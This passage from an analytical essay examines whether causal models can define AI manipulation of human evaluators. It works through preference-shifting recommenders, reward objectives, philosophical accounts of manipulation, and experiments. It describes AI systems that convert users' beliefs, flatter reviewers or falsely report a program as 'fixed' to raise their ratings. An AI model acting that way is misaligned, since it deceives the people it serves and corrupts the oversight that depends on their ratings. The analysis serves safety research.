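where H is the number of steps, or horizon. The same reward function scores every step, even those at which the person is in some other cognitive state. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state that the agent could bring about. When there is such a policy, it is the natural one to choose, since every version of the person agrees on it.

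### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. At the next step, Bob is a conspiracy theorist if the system showed them and has his natural outlook if it did nothing.

| Who is rating | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his natural outlook | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

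Each version of Bob judges every step, including those at which he is the other version. With his natural outlook, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe in them. As a conspiracy theorist, he wants the system to show them even to someone with his old outlook. Over three steps, a system that never shows them scores 30 by Bob's natural standard and −300 by the conspiracy theorist's. A system that always shows them scores −300 by the natural standard and 300 by the conspiracy theorist's. No policy is best by both standards, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

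Suppose the designer lets Bob rate each step as it happens and adds up the ratings. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time works roughly this way. Bob starts with his natural outlook, so only the first showing lowers the total by 100 points, and each later one raises it by 100.

| Number of steps | Never showing them | Always showing them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
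| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove that a similar result holds beyond these particular numbers, for a class of cases with two reward functions and a change that the agent can't undo. In these cases, if the agent can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it ever could without it, the best policy over a long enough horizon is to cause the change.

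Shortening the horizon would protect Bob, but it can reward other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets a good rating at first and then leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead chooses clickbait because it doesn't account for this later disillusionment, which a longer horizon could include.

Adding up Bob's ratings assumes that a point from one version of him is worth the same as a point from the other. Someone who accepts that assumption could also accept the result, since perhaps conversion is good for Bob if he really gains 100 points at every step afterward. But adding up ratings also gives each version a reason to exaggerate. Over ten steps, Bob with his natural outlook could prevent the conversion by rating the first showing below −800 instead of at −100. Bob the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings until conversion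 again gave the higher total, and so on without end.

Adding up ratings can even favor influencing a person who, both before and after being influenced, prefers that the AI do nothing. Suppose the person initially rates doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0, and after being influenced rates them at 25 and 20. Over three steps, doing nothing throughout totals 15, while influencing the person twice and then doing nothing totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

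### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or do nothing. If it nudges her, she is energetic at the next step. Otherwise, she is tired. When tired, she rates doing nothing at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energetic, she rates doing nothing at −100 and a nudge at 100. Her energetic self also wants the trainer to nudge her when she is tired and doesn't want it.

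Apart from the names, this is the same DR-MDP as Bob's, and the actions have the same effects and earn the same ratings. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would not want the recommender to convert Bob. One could say that the energetic Diana better represents her "higher self", but nobody would say this of Bob the conspiracy theorist.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has a uniquely correct answer, the structure of the DR-MDP may not be enough to identify it.

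### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that might seem able to separate the two cases. They differ mainly in which version of the person scores each step. The last column of the table assumes that Bob starts with his natural outlook and that Diana starts tired.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Influence it rewards | Where it fails | Best policy for both Bob and Diana |
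|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Moving the person into a state with higher ratings | Later ratings can outweigh a present objection | Influence, over more than two steps |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for every step | Producing someone who approves of what happened | Earlier objections count for nothing | Influence, even over one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, for every step | Anything that serves the person's original aims | It can entrench those aims or make the later person miserable | Do nothing |
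| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the agent | Anything that serves those natural aims | It gives up on helping people develop better aims | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step | None, since the agent must leave the person's natural development unchanged | It may allow little except inaction | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step | Influence that pays immediately | It favours clickbait and prevents planning | Do nothing |
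| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Anything that serves that version | Someone has to choose the version | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person | Only influence that no version rates below inaction | It may allow nothing except inaction | Do nothing |

None of the eight treats Bob and Diana differently unless the designer favours a different version of the person in each case. Final reward permits the most influence. Even over a single step, converting Bob into a conspiracy theorist earns 100, as judged by the person he becomes, while leaving him alone earns 10.

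Several of these objectives resemble designs from earlier in the debate. Everitt and Hutter's agent that optimises its current reward function uses something like initial reward, and Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives, when used with a policy baseline, are close to natural shifts reward. Carroll and colleagues compare standard training of language models on human feedback to final reward, because raters judge a response after it has affected them. The reviewer in the repair example also gives a rating only after reading "fixed".

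Some of the objectives that leave Bob alone give troubling results for Derek, an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to start, but if he became a poet, he would hate it and rate every further step at −10. An agent that maximises initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, because it scores every step by his original preferences. Natural shifts reward has the same result. So an agent that ignores every change in a person's aims may still change them, and may leave the person worse off by their own later standard.

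Another suggestion is to avoid the choice by treating the person's cognitive state as part of the state of the world, which turns the problem into an ordinary decision process with one reward function. Carroll and colleagues prove that any of these objectives can take that form if each state records the whole history and the agent receives all its reward at the end. But the designer still has to choose an objective before writing the reward function.

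### Giving every version a veto

The objective that tries hardest to avoid taking sides is ParetoUD. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the person considers it at least as good as having the agent do nothing:

expected total of R_θ under the policy ≥ expected total of R_θ under inaction, for every θ.

Inaction always passes this test. To find something better where possible, the designer compares the policies that pass and discards any that is worse than another by someone's standard and better by no one's. The remaining policies are Pareto efficient, which gives the objective its name.

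The objective works for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to do either. The Taylor who becomes a cook would prefer cooking and the Taylor who becomes a teacher would prefer teaching, so the choice between the careers is normatively ambiguous. But all three versions of Taylor, including the undecided one, agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so persuading Taylor to take either career is unambiguously desirable. The objective allows the AI system to change what Taylor wants, which a ban on influence would not.

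The same objective allows only inaction with Bob. Showing him conspiracy theories at just one of three steps lowers the total by his natural standard from 30 to 10 + 10 − 100 = −80, so his natural self vetoes it. Diana's tired self vetoes every nudge for the same reason. If any version of the person thinks inaction is the best possible policy, the agent can do only what that version considers equally good.

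The veto also becomes more restrictive as the agent becomes more persuasive, because the test includes every cognitive state the agent could bring about, whether or not it ever would. Suppose a tutor could, by behaving very strangely, give a student a lasting hatred of help. That possible version of the student would have a veto over ordinary lessons. The designer could exclude it on the grounds that nobody could legitimately come to hate help, but that requires a judgment about legitimacy, which the objective was meant to avoid.

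Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the test may be too strict. They suggest that if no action passes, designers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. This may be good advice for someone planning a political recommender, but it is less persuasive for a therapy chatbot, since people often seek therapy to change habits of thought that part of them wants to keep.

Carroll and colleagues applied all eight objectives to five small examples and judged the results by their own rough sense of what is acceptable. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoided a clearly bad result in all five, mostly by recommending inaction. The only other objective that did so was privileged reward, with a version chosen to suit each case.

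### The argument in premises

The comparison between Bob and Diana is an instance of a more general argument:

1. Two cases have the same model, apart from the names of its parts.
2. A rule that reads only the model gives the same verdict on both cases.
3. The two cases deserve different verdicts.
4. Therefore, the rule gives the wrong verdict on at least one of them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any disagreement has to be about the premises themselves.

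The phrase "apart from the names" is essential because a rule that can use the labels "conspiracy theorist" and "energetic" can get both cases right by favouring the energetic version of Diana and the natural version of Bob. Carroll and colleagues agree that a designer could choose a special objective for each simple example. They imagine a single environment that starts at random in either Bob's situation or Diana's, and write that any objective would go wrong in one of them. This is true of a general-purpose objective that treats the two situations alike. But an objective with separate instructions for Bob and Diana could succeed in both, because someone would have written the normative judgment into it.

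The claim that the cases deserve different verdicts can be disputed. Carroll and colleagues assume it only for the sake of argument. They rate leaving Diana alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess, since nudging may be paternalistic. Someone who thinks an agent should respect what people want at the moment could say that the system should leave both Bob and Diana alone, in which case the shared model would cause no difficulty.

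A rule that cannot distinguish the stories also has some merit. Suppose two political campaigns use the same methods on similar voters, with the same effects on what those voters want. Many people would want a rule against manipulation to treat the campaigns alike, whichever party the person applying it supports. A rule based only on the causal model does this automatically. If the only reason to treat Bob and Diana differently is that the designer likes exercise and dislikes conspiracy theories, the different verdicts may reflect the designer's tastes.

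We can avoid this worry by comparing two cases with the same subject matter. Suppose an AI system shows Bob documents about a chemical leak at the factory where he works. He would rather not see them, but once he has seen some he wants to see more, and his ratings are the same as before. In one case the documents are genuine, and in the other the AI has forged them. The DR-MDP is the same in both cases, because it doesn't represent whether the documents are genuine. Almost everyone would judge the forgery more harshly, including people who think the AI should respect Bob's wish not to know.

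With this pair, the argument succeeds against any rule that uses only the DR-MDP and must give a definite verdict. A rule that is allowed to abstain could avoid getting these cases wrong. Whether a case is normatively ambiguous depends only on the model, so the rule could detect every ambiguous case and leave the normative decision to a person.

### Precedents

Other fields have used arguments of this kind. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even a complete description of how a person behaves doesn't reveal what they want. The paper models a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

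For example, suppose a reviewer approves polished programs whether or not they work. The reviewer might want working programs but be too easily impressed by polish, or they might want polish and choose flawlessly. They could even want unpolished programs and always choose the opposite of what they want. All three explanations predict the same approvals. But an agent that polishes a broken program exploits a weakness in the reviewer who wants working programs, while giving the reviewer who wants polish what they want.

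Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour isn't enough to identify what they want. Reversing both the reward function and the planner gives an explanation of about the same complexity in which the person wants the opposite. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as one in which the person wants to do exactly what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conclude that anyone inferring preferences needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They present the result as an instance of Hume's principle that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. They also suggest defining manipulation as pushing people towards situations where they choose very badly by the standard of their own reward function. Applying that definition requires choosing a reward function first.

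Carroll and colleagues assume an easier case, in which the designer already knows how each version of the person rates everything. The designer still has to decide which of those ratings to act on.

A second precedent comes from work on actual causation, the study of whether one particular event caused another. Suppose lightning and a dropped match both reach a dry forest, and either alone would have started a fire. Many people would say the match was a cause of the fire. Now suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote into a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned. Either the antidote or the absence of poison would have been enough for the drinker to survive. Few people would say the antidote caused the drinker's survival. Yet both cases have the same causal model, in which an outcome occurs if at least one of two conditions holds, and both conditions hold.

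*Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) notes that people's judgments about causes can differ even when the models match exactly. According to the paper, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl suggested adding information about what is normal, and Ned Hall, Christopher Hitchcock and others developed the idea. Coffee is normally free of poison, so the antidote made no difference to what one would expect. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) builds this into the formal theory by ranking situations by how normal they are.

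The ranking is as precise as the rest of the model, but it isn't part of the causal equations. "Normal" can refer to what usually happens or to what people ought to do. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* deliberately leaves the word ambiguous because it conjectures that both senses affect causal judgments similarly. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) leaves the question of why people's judgments of causation should depend on normality at all to future philosophical work. So this precedent supports the claim that the equations need a supplement, but it doesn't show that the supplement must always be a value judgment.

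Research on causal fairness offers a clearer example of a value judgment. In 2017, Niki Kilbertus and colleagues proposed that an analyst declare which variables may acceptably carry the influence of a trait such as gender. In Silvia Chiappa's 2019 method, the analyst labels whole paths as fair or unfair. A decision is then fair if it would have been the same had the person's trait differed only along the unfair paths. As in the Berkeley example, the labels come from the analyst, not from the diagram or the data.

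### Whether the shared model is too coarse

A defender of causal structure can reply that Bob and Diana share a model only because the model leaves out what makes their cases different. A DR-MDP represents a person's whole mind with a single variable and an influence only by its effects on that variable and on the world, so two different cases can easily fit the same model.

This reply works for the chemical leak. If the designer adds a variable for whether there was a leak, genuine documents depend on it and forged ones do not. Setting the variable to "no leak" would then change what an honest AI shows Bob, but not what a forger shows him. The two cases now have different models, and a rule based on whether beliefs follow the facts can separate them.

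Bob and Diana may also differ in how they feel about changing. When Diana is tired, she might not want a nudge but might still be glad to become someone who exercises, while Bob may dread becoming a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent such preferences only indirectly, since its reward functions don't rate changes from one cognitive state to another. They suggest that adding explicit ratings of such changes might capture more of what makes an influence legitimate.

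They also respond to the general complaint that their model is incomplete. They argue that, in practice, developers will find it very hard to represent everything relevant or to learn it from people's feedback. A learning method could easily infer the same ratings in two situations that call for different behaviour. This limit on what developers can find out is a serious problem for anyone building a system, but it doesn't show that a sufficiently detailed model would fail to separate the cases.

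It is hard to see how an argument of this kind could rule out every possible causal model at once. Most philosophers accept that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some matter of fact. If so, whenever two cases deserve different verdicts, some more detailed model will represent the difference. Showing that two such cases share a model can therefore refute only that model, or a particular rule for reading it. The argument also doesn't apply to a view based on intentions or accurate beliefs unless someone finds two cases that match in those respects as well and still deserve different verdicts.

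But a model can separate two cases without determining which one is manipulation. Suppose the designer adds ratings of change, and both the tired Diana and the conspiracy theorist Bob oppose changing. Under one rule, an agent may change people only in ways they accept beforehand, so it must leave both of them as they are. Under another, it may change people in ways they will be glad of afterwards, so it could nudge Diana and, if Bob would be relieved to have his old outlook back, stop showing him conspiracy theories. Nothing in the model favours either rule. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that a designer who models beliefs separately from preferences still has to choose an objective that doesn't reward deceiving people.

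So a norm is needed even if Bob and Diana have different models, because someone has to decide which facts matter and how, however many facts the model contains. Defenders of causal structure can accept this and still argue that a designer might need only one general principle, such as "don't cause false beliefs", and could then use the causal model to settle thousands of particular cases. Armstrong and Mindermann hope for something similar in their own field, where a few minimal assumptions might let developers learn the rest from data.

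A more recent proposal shows how hard it can be to keep the assumptions few. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) replaces the single cognitive state with layers, including short-term wants, practical goals, a sense of identity, and abstract values. This helps with Diana, whose wish to stay on the couch looks like a short-term want, while exercise may serve a longer-term commitment. Bob's objection to conspiracy theories probably comes from his values. The layered models of the two cases differ in a way that matches most people's verdicts, provided the longer-term layers have more authority. But people sometimes have good reason to let a present feeling override a long-standing commitment, as when someone who has always seen themselves as a loyal employee begins to feel uneasy about what the company is asking them to do.

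Besides using the layers, Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to influence people's preferences only in ways that keep those preferences coherent, reflectively endorsed, epistemically grounded, "bounded against manipulation", and empowering under uncertainty. A converted Bob might well be coherent and endorse his new outlook on reflection. But if the conspiracy theories are false, the requirement of epistemic grounding would rule out his conversion, much as the truth-tracking view would. Some influences involve no false beliefs, such as one that changes what a person finds worthwhile. For these, the main test is the requirement about manipulation, which people can apply only if they already know which influences are manipulative.

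## Whether the evaluator's mind can be divided into a reasoning part and a vulnerable part

Most of the diagrams so far draw the reviewer's mind as a single node, such as a belief or a cognitive state. Evidence and flattery both enter that node and both raise the rating, so the arrows can't separate them. If a designer replaced the node with several smaller ones, such as attention, inference, emotion and trust, manipulation might have its own arrows. The designer could then block those arrows and keep the others without knowing what the agent intends. Views about manipulation differ mainly on whether this can work.

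### Replacing one node with several

Medicine has a similar problem with total cholesterol, which includes LDL, which tends to go with more heart disease, and HDL, which tends to go with less. The effect of raising total cholesterol by 20 points depends on which kind goes up, so "raise total cholesterol by 20 points" doesn't describe a single intervention. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* concludes that total cholesterol is unsuitable as a cause in a study of this sort. More generally, Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, assumes that some variables are better than others for causal analysis, and notes that conclusions about what causes what can depend on which are chosen.

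A reviewer's confidence may be like total cholesterol, which combines parts with different effects, so that an intervention on the total is ambiguous. One reviewer may be 90% confident in a program because it passed its tests, and another because the agent praised their judgment and put them in a good mood. The second reviewer's confidence may be gone by the next morning. If so, do(belief = 0.9) is ambiguous too, and the solution is to show the parts separately in the causal diagram.

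Suppose the test results come from a machine that the agent can't alter, but the agent can add praise to its report. The finer diagram has two routes:

test result → inference → confidence → rating

praise → mood → confidence → rating

The reviewer's confidence starts at 0.5. A passed test adds 0.3, a failed test subtracts 0.3, and praise adds 0.1. If the designer blocks the arrow from praise to mood, the agent gets credit for 0.8 after a pass and 0.2 after a failure, whether or not it praises the reviewer. The earlier obstacles to dividing a rating do not arise here. The effects add up, so there is no interaction to assign, and the routes share no variable before the reviewer's confidence, so there is no recanting witness. The choice of default also matters little, because assuming that the agent always praises the reviewer would add the same 0.1 to every score.

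This scheme doesn't catch lies. If the agent could fake the test result, the fake would reach the reviewer along the permitted route, and the reviewer would reason correctly from it. But a defender can use the truth-tracking view for lies and the finer nodes for influence that involves no false belief, such as some appeals to guilt or fear. The truth-tracking view handles that kind of influence worst. Whether this combination works depends on whether real influence divides as neatly as praise and test results do here.

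### Four accounts of manipulation as diagrams

Philosophers have long disagreed about which ways of influencing a mind are manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. It also discusses Klenk's proposal that manipulators are indifferent to whether their influence reveals reasons. A designer could try to represent each account using the finer nodes.

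| Account | Nodes the designer needs | What the designer would block | What the designer must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Deliberation, and a route around it | Influence on a choice that skips deliberation | Which shortcuts people may properly rely on |
| Trickery | Belief, desire, emotion and attention | Influence that moves any of these away from its ideal | What the ideals are |
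| Pressure | The cost of refusing | Influence that works by raising this cost | Which costs are unfair, and how large they may be |
| Indifference | The process that selects the message | Messages selected only for their effect | What counts as a reason |

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason fits the diagram best, because the definition concerns the route the influence takes rather than its result. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine, since it would change what someone buys without any deliberation. But a person who gives in to nagging or a guilt trip has usually thought about it, so a strict reading of the definition excludes most everyday manipulation.

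A looser reading, which forbids all non-rational influence, is too broad. Klenk (2024) points out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that people often accept testimony at face value if they trust the source, and that mental shortcuts such as choosing a familiar option can be sensible. The reviewer in the repair example also takes "fixed" at face value, so on the looser reading a truthful report bypasses the reviewer's reason as much as a false one.

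The designer could instead treat some emotional appeals as part of reasoning. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, accept that good deliberation takes account of relevant emotional information. The graphic smoking warnings mentioned earlier may help deliberation by making smokers attend to a danger they already knew about.

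An agent can do the same for a reviewer. Suppose a reviewer is about to approve a payroll program without running the last check. The agent reminds them, truthfully, of an employee who couldn't pay the rent after an earlier version failed. The reviewer already knew about this, but now they worry, run the check and find a fault. The route is

story → worry → attention → check → belief.

If the designer blocks the arrow from story to worry, the reviewer approves a broken program. Now suppose the agent tells the same story so that the reviewer spends the afternoon on a check that can't reveal anything and has no time to look at the part the agent repaired badly. The arrows are the same, but most people would call only the second appeal manipulative.

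The functions can help separate these two cases if everyone agrees on the reviewer's goal. If the goal is to approve only working programs, the designer can calculate how often each check would improve the decision, and so which check deserves attention. This is harder when people disagree about the goal, as they often do with political opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that once some emotional appeals count as rational, deciding which ones are rational is close to answering the question that "bypassing reason" was supposed to answer.

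Some philosophers deny that manipulation bypasses reason. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators turn a person's capacity to respond to reasons against them. If he is right, blocking the routes that avoid the reasoning node would not prevent manipulation, because manipulation runs through that node. One problem with Renzo's view is that people have several kinds of reasons, including moral and prudential ones, and it isn't clear which of them a manipulator must interfere with.

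### Ideals, pressure and selection

Trickery accounts of manipulation cover more than false beliefs. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice.

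The designer can easily draw the ideal for a belief by adding the relevant fact to the diagram and comparing the belief with it. The ideal for an emotion is harder to draw, because no measurement of the office reveals how guilty a reviewer should feel about rejecting a colleague's program. The designer could add a node called "appropriate guilt", but would then have to write the function that determines how much guilt is appropriate.

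Philosophers also disagree about whose ideals determine whether an influence is manipulative. Some say the manipulator must regard the mental state it induces as faulty, while others say the state must actually be faulty. Suppose an agent mistakenly regards heavy guilt as the right response to rejecting any program, and induces that guilt in a reviewer. The agent manipulates the reviewer by the second standard but not the first.

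Charm, nagging and emotional blackmail are counterexamples to the trickery account, because they can work without any faulty belief or emotion. They fit the pressure account better. In an early example by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear to a patient that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is best but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor.

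Causal structure can help distinguish a threat from a warning. The doctor creates the bad consequence of refusing, while someone who warns that a server will shut down at midnight reports a consequence that exists anyway. Removing the message would remove the first consequence but not the second. But people also create such consequences legitimately, as an employer does by setting a deadline. The line between manipulation and coercion is no easier to draw. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say that pressure becomes coercion when it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist, and a designer can't determine what is unreasonable from the size of an effect.

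In 2025 Noggle tried to unite trickery and pressure by treating both as ways of inducing mistakes. He argues that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgment. Modeling this requires one node for what the reviewer thinks best and another for what they do, and the gap between them might be measurable without relying on anyone else's opinion of the reviewer. This comes closer to a structural test than the other accounts do. But a reviewer who approves a harmless program to end an hour of nagging may reasonably think the peace is worth it, in which case there is no gap even though the agent nagged them into approving.

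On the indifference account, the missing node is in the process that selects what to say, not in the reviewer's mind. Klenk explains how the account can apply to a system without intentions. For example, a company may automatically test many versions of a web page and keep whichever sells most. That version may use a manipulative design even if nobody asked for one, because nothing in the procedure favoured pages that give customers good reasons.

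A training procedure that keeps whatever earns high ratings works similarly. If it selects a truthful report and a flattering one only because both please the reviewer, both seem objectionable under the indifference account. That is a fair criticism of the procedure, but it is odd to object to the truthful report. The developer could avoid this result by making ratings depend on whether a message reveals reasons, but the raters would first need a definition of a reason.

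Designers could also forbid everything that any of these accounts forbids. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) takes roughly this approach. Its definition of manipulation combines the bypassing of rational deliberation with faulty mental states and other conditions, and it includes the graphic smoking warnings even though they need not harm anyone. A wide definition may be prudent for safety, but Klenk objects that different kinds of influence need different remedies. For example, a disclaimer may expose a hidden influence but does little against pressure.

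The philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts that any set of conditions can define manipulation. He treats it as a cluster of features that cases share to varying degrees, including exploiting a vulnerability, lacking transparency, and departing from what people expect in the situation. If he is right, no fixed set of arrows in a causal diagram can identify manipulation, and one of the features, departing from expectations, depends on custom.

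### Beliefs that move together

A designer who had settled on an account would still have to find its nodes in a real person. The recommender simulation by Farquhar and colleagues could protect users' preferences while letting the system earn their loyalty because the programmers had written the two as separate variables, but a person's beliefs are much more tightly coupled.

Suppose half of all programs work, and the reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is honest. An honest agent reports the truth, while a dishonest one always writes "fixed". The reviewer should then expect to read "fixed" 75% of the time. When they do read it, Bayes' rule gives

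P(program works) = 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67

P(agent is honest) = 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33.

The same word makes the reviewer more confident in the program and less confident in the agent, so the designer can't hold one belief fixed without distorting the other. If the designer treats trust in the agent as the vulnerable part and freezes it at 0.5, the simulated reviewer becomes 75% confident that the program works, which is more than the evidence supports.

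Now suppose the agent flatters the reviewer beforehand and raises their trust from 0.5 to 0.9. After reading "fixed", the reviewer is 0.50/0.55, or 91%, confident in the program instead of 67%. The flattery changed the reviewer's trust, and the reasoning part, though correct at every later step, passed the effect on to the rating.

Blocking all influence on trust would be a mistake, since an agent can also earn it. In this example, an agent that admits a failure proves that it is honest, because a dishonest one would never admit it. The designer would have to allow the agent's record to influence trust but not its charm. But a graceful apology for an earlier mistake is both part of the record and charming, and dividing the reviewer's mind further will not show how much of the resulting trust is deserved.

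Some messages can't be divided. A surgeon can describe the same operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and there is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose it when they hear the first description. An agent that reports on a program must likewise list either the passed tests or the failed tests first. To remove the effect of the wording, the designer has to imagine how the reviewer would have responded to a different wording, and neither version is neutral. Deliberate use of wording can still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the situation to a crowded train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but a man who uses this as cover to push a rival out of the door still does something wrong.

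El-Sayed and colleagues define rational persuasion as relying on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They define manipulation as exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. They consider the distinction important in theory but "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who gives a client good scientific evidence for exercising more and also shames them about their body.

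Researchers still use the distinction. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) holds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's rational scrutiny. This criterion works well enough for sorting clear cases but is less useful for training an agent. Training requires a score for the coach's whole conversation, and the agent will have reason to look for whatever that score misses.

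### Letting the evaluator label the arrows

Instead of relying on the designer for the labels, a system could learn them from the person it influences, as Ashton and Franklin (2022) propose in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't. People also care about how their preferences change. They generally welcome changes that come from their own learning, but may object to the same change if somebody else causes it without permission.

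Ashton and Franklin criticise path-specific objectives and similar methods for ignoring this. Some users like the way a recommender changes their tastes, and a method that removes every incentive to change them treats welcome and unwelcome changes alike. "Causal analysis alone won't cut it," they write. They suggest a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers in advance. In the repair example, the reviewer could declare that a demonstration may change their mind but praise may not. The reviewer would then supply the missing labels, and the designer would not have to judge what the reviewer ought to think.

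But the agent may be able to change the labels too. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could first influence a user's meta-preferences and then change their tastes with their full approval. They expect this to be harder because meta-preferences are more stable. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what a person wants for lunch, but not their wish to be healthy. A serious illness can change that wish, and nobody knows how easily a persuasive system could change it.

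Adding more levels doesn't remove the problem, since an agent might also influence preferences about meta-preferences. Recording the reviewer's wishes before the agent says anything would have the same drawback as initial reward, which gives no weight to what the person learns later.

The evaluator's consent also does not always protect the people who depend on the ratings. A reviewer may enjoy flattery and be happy for it to influence them. By their own labels, the agent does nothing wrong, yet their ratings become less useful to the employer who relies on them and to the people who use the program. Deferring to a user's wishes about their own mind is a modest norm that many people would accept for a recommender that serves only that user, but an evaluator's ratings also affect other people.

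### A boundary around the person

Another proposal would do without preferences altogether. According to *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, an AI system could respect the boundary between a person and their environment without knowing what the person wants. In his post *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, from 2022, Andrew Critch gives a mathematical definition of such a boundary. He divides the world into an environment E, a person's insides V, and a boundary with a passive part P (roughly, perception) and an active part A (roughly, action). Outside influence should reach the person only through P. Critch calls anything that gets in another way infiltration, and measures it at each step by

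I(V_next, A_next ; E | V, A, P).

This is conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing the environment would add to a prediction of the person's next internal state and action if one already knew their present state and what they perceive. If it is zero, information about the environment reaches the person only through perception.

The measure identifies some serious wrongs, such as controlling a person through a brain implant, but it doesn't help with reports. Once we know the reviewer's state and the words they see, knowing the program's state doesn't improve our prediction of what they will think. Infiltration is therefore zero whether the report is true, false or flattering. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* defines a boundary violation as infiltration, and a reader of that post objected that protection against side channels does little for someone an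 attacker can hijack through the senses.

Critch also distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. Two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA cross each other's boundaries, but neither violates the other's if each opens according to its own decision rule. Perhaps an agent likewise respects a reviewer if it changes their mind only in ways their decision rule allows. But a decision rule in this sense describes how the person responds, and Critch stresses that its accuracy does not measure how well they decide. If a reviewer is easily flattered, their rule includes that weakness, so an agent that flatters them still respects the rule. A designer who wants to protect the reviewer has to substitute the rule of someone less gullible.

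Statistics alone probably can't locate the boundary, either. Critch's boundary is a kind of Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes the inside independent of the outside once their values are known. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, argue that this concept doesn't provide a single principled boundary between an agent and its environment. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), a commentary on that article, suggests that the blanket is "in the eye of the beholder". Suppose a reviewer keeps notes on which agents to trust and consults them before every rating. An agent that edits the notes has breached the boundary if they count as part of the reviewer, but if they count as part of the environment, it has only changed something the reviewer will later read.

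### Choosing and naming the variables

Researchers have good reason to separate LDL from HDL cholesterol because the two have measurably different relationships with heart disease. People call LDL "bad cholesterol" because they don't want heart disease. Experiments might similarly show that praise and test results change a reviewer's confidence through different processes, and that confidence gained from praise fades sooner. That would justify drawing the processes as separate nodes in a causal diagram, but it wouldn't show that an agent is permitted to use one and not the other.

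Names such as "reasoning" and "vulnerability" hide this step because they already imply which route to block. If the designer renamed the routes "route 1" and "route 2", nothing in the diagram would show which one to block. The same is true of "earned trust", "appropriate guilt" and "relevant attention". Refining the diagram therefore moves the normative assumption into the choice and naming of variables, and into the functions for any variables that represent ideals.

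Dividing the evaluator's mind this way is still useful. People who can't agree on a definition of manipulation may well agree that a reviewer should run another check out of concern for unpaid employees, but should not approve a program because the agent praised the reviewer. Once they have labelled those routes of influence as acceptable or unacceptable, the designer can use the functions to calculate how much an agent gains from each.

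## What experiments with human evaluators measure and what they assume

Researchers who measure manipulation in experiments also have to decide which routes of influence are acceptable before they can count the unacceptable ones. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind team tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. They separately measure how often the model uses certain manipulative techniques and how often people change their beliefs or behaviour.

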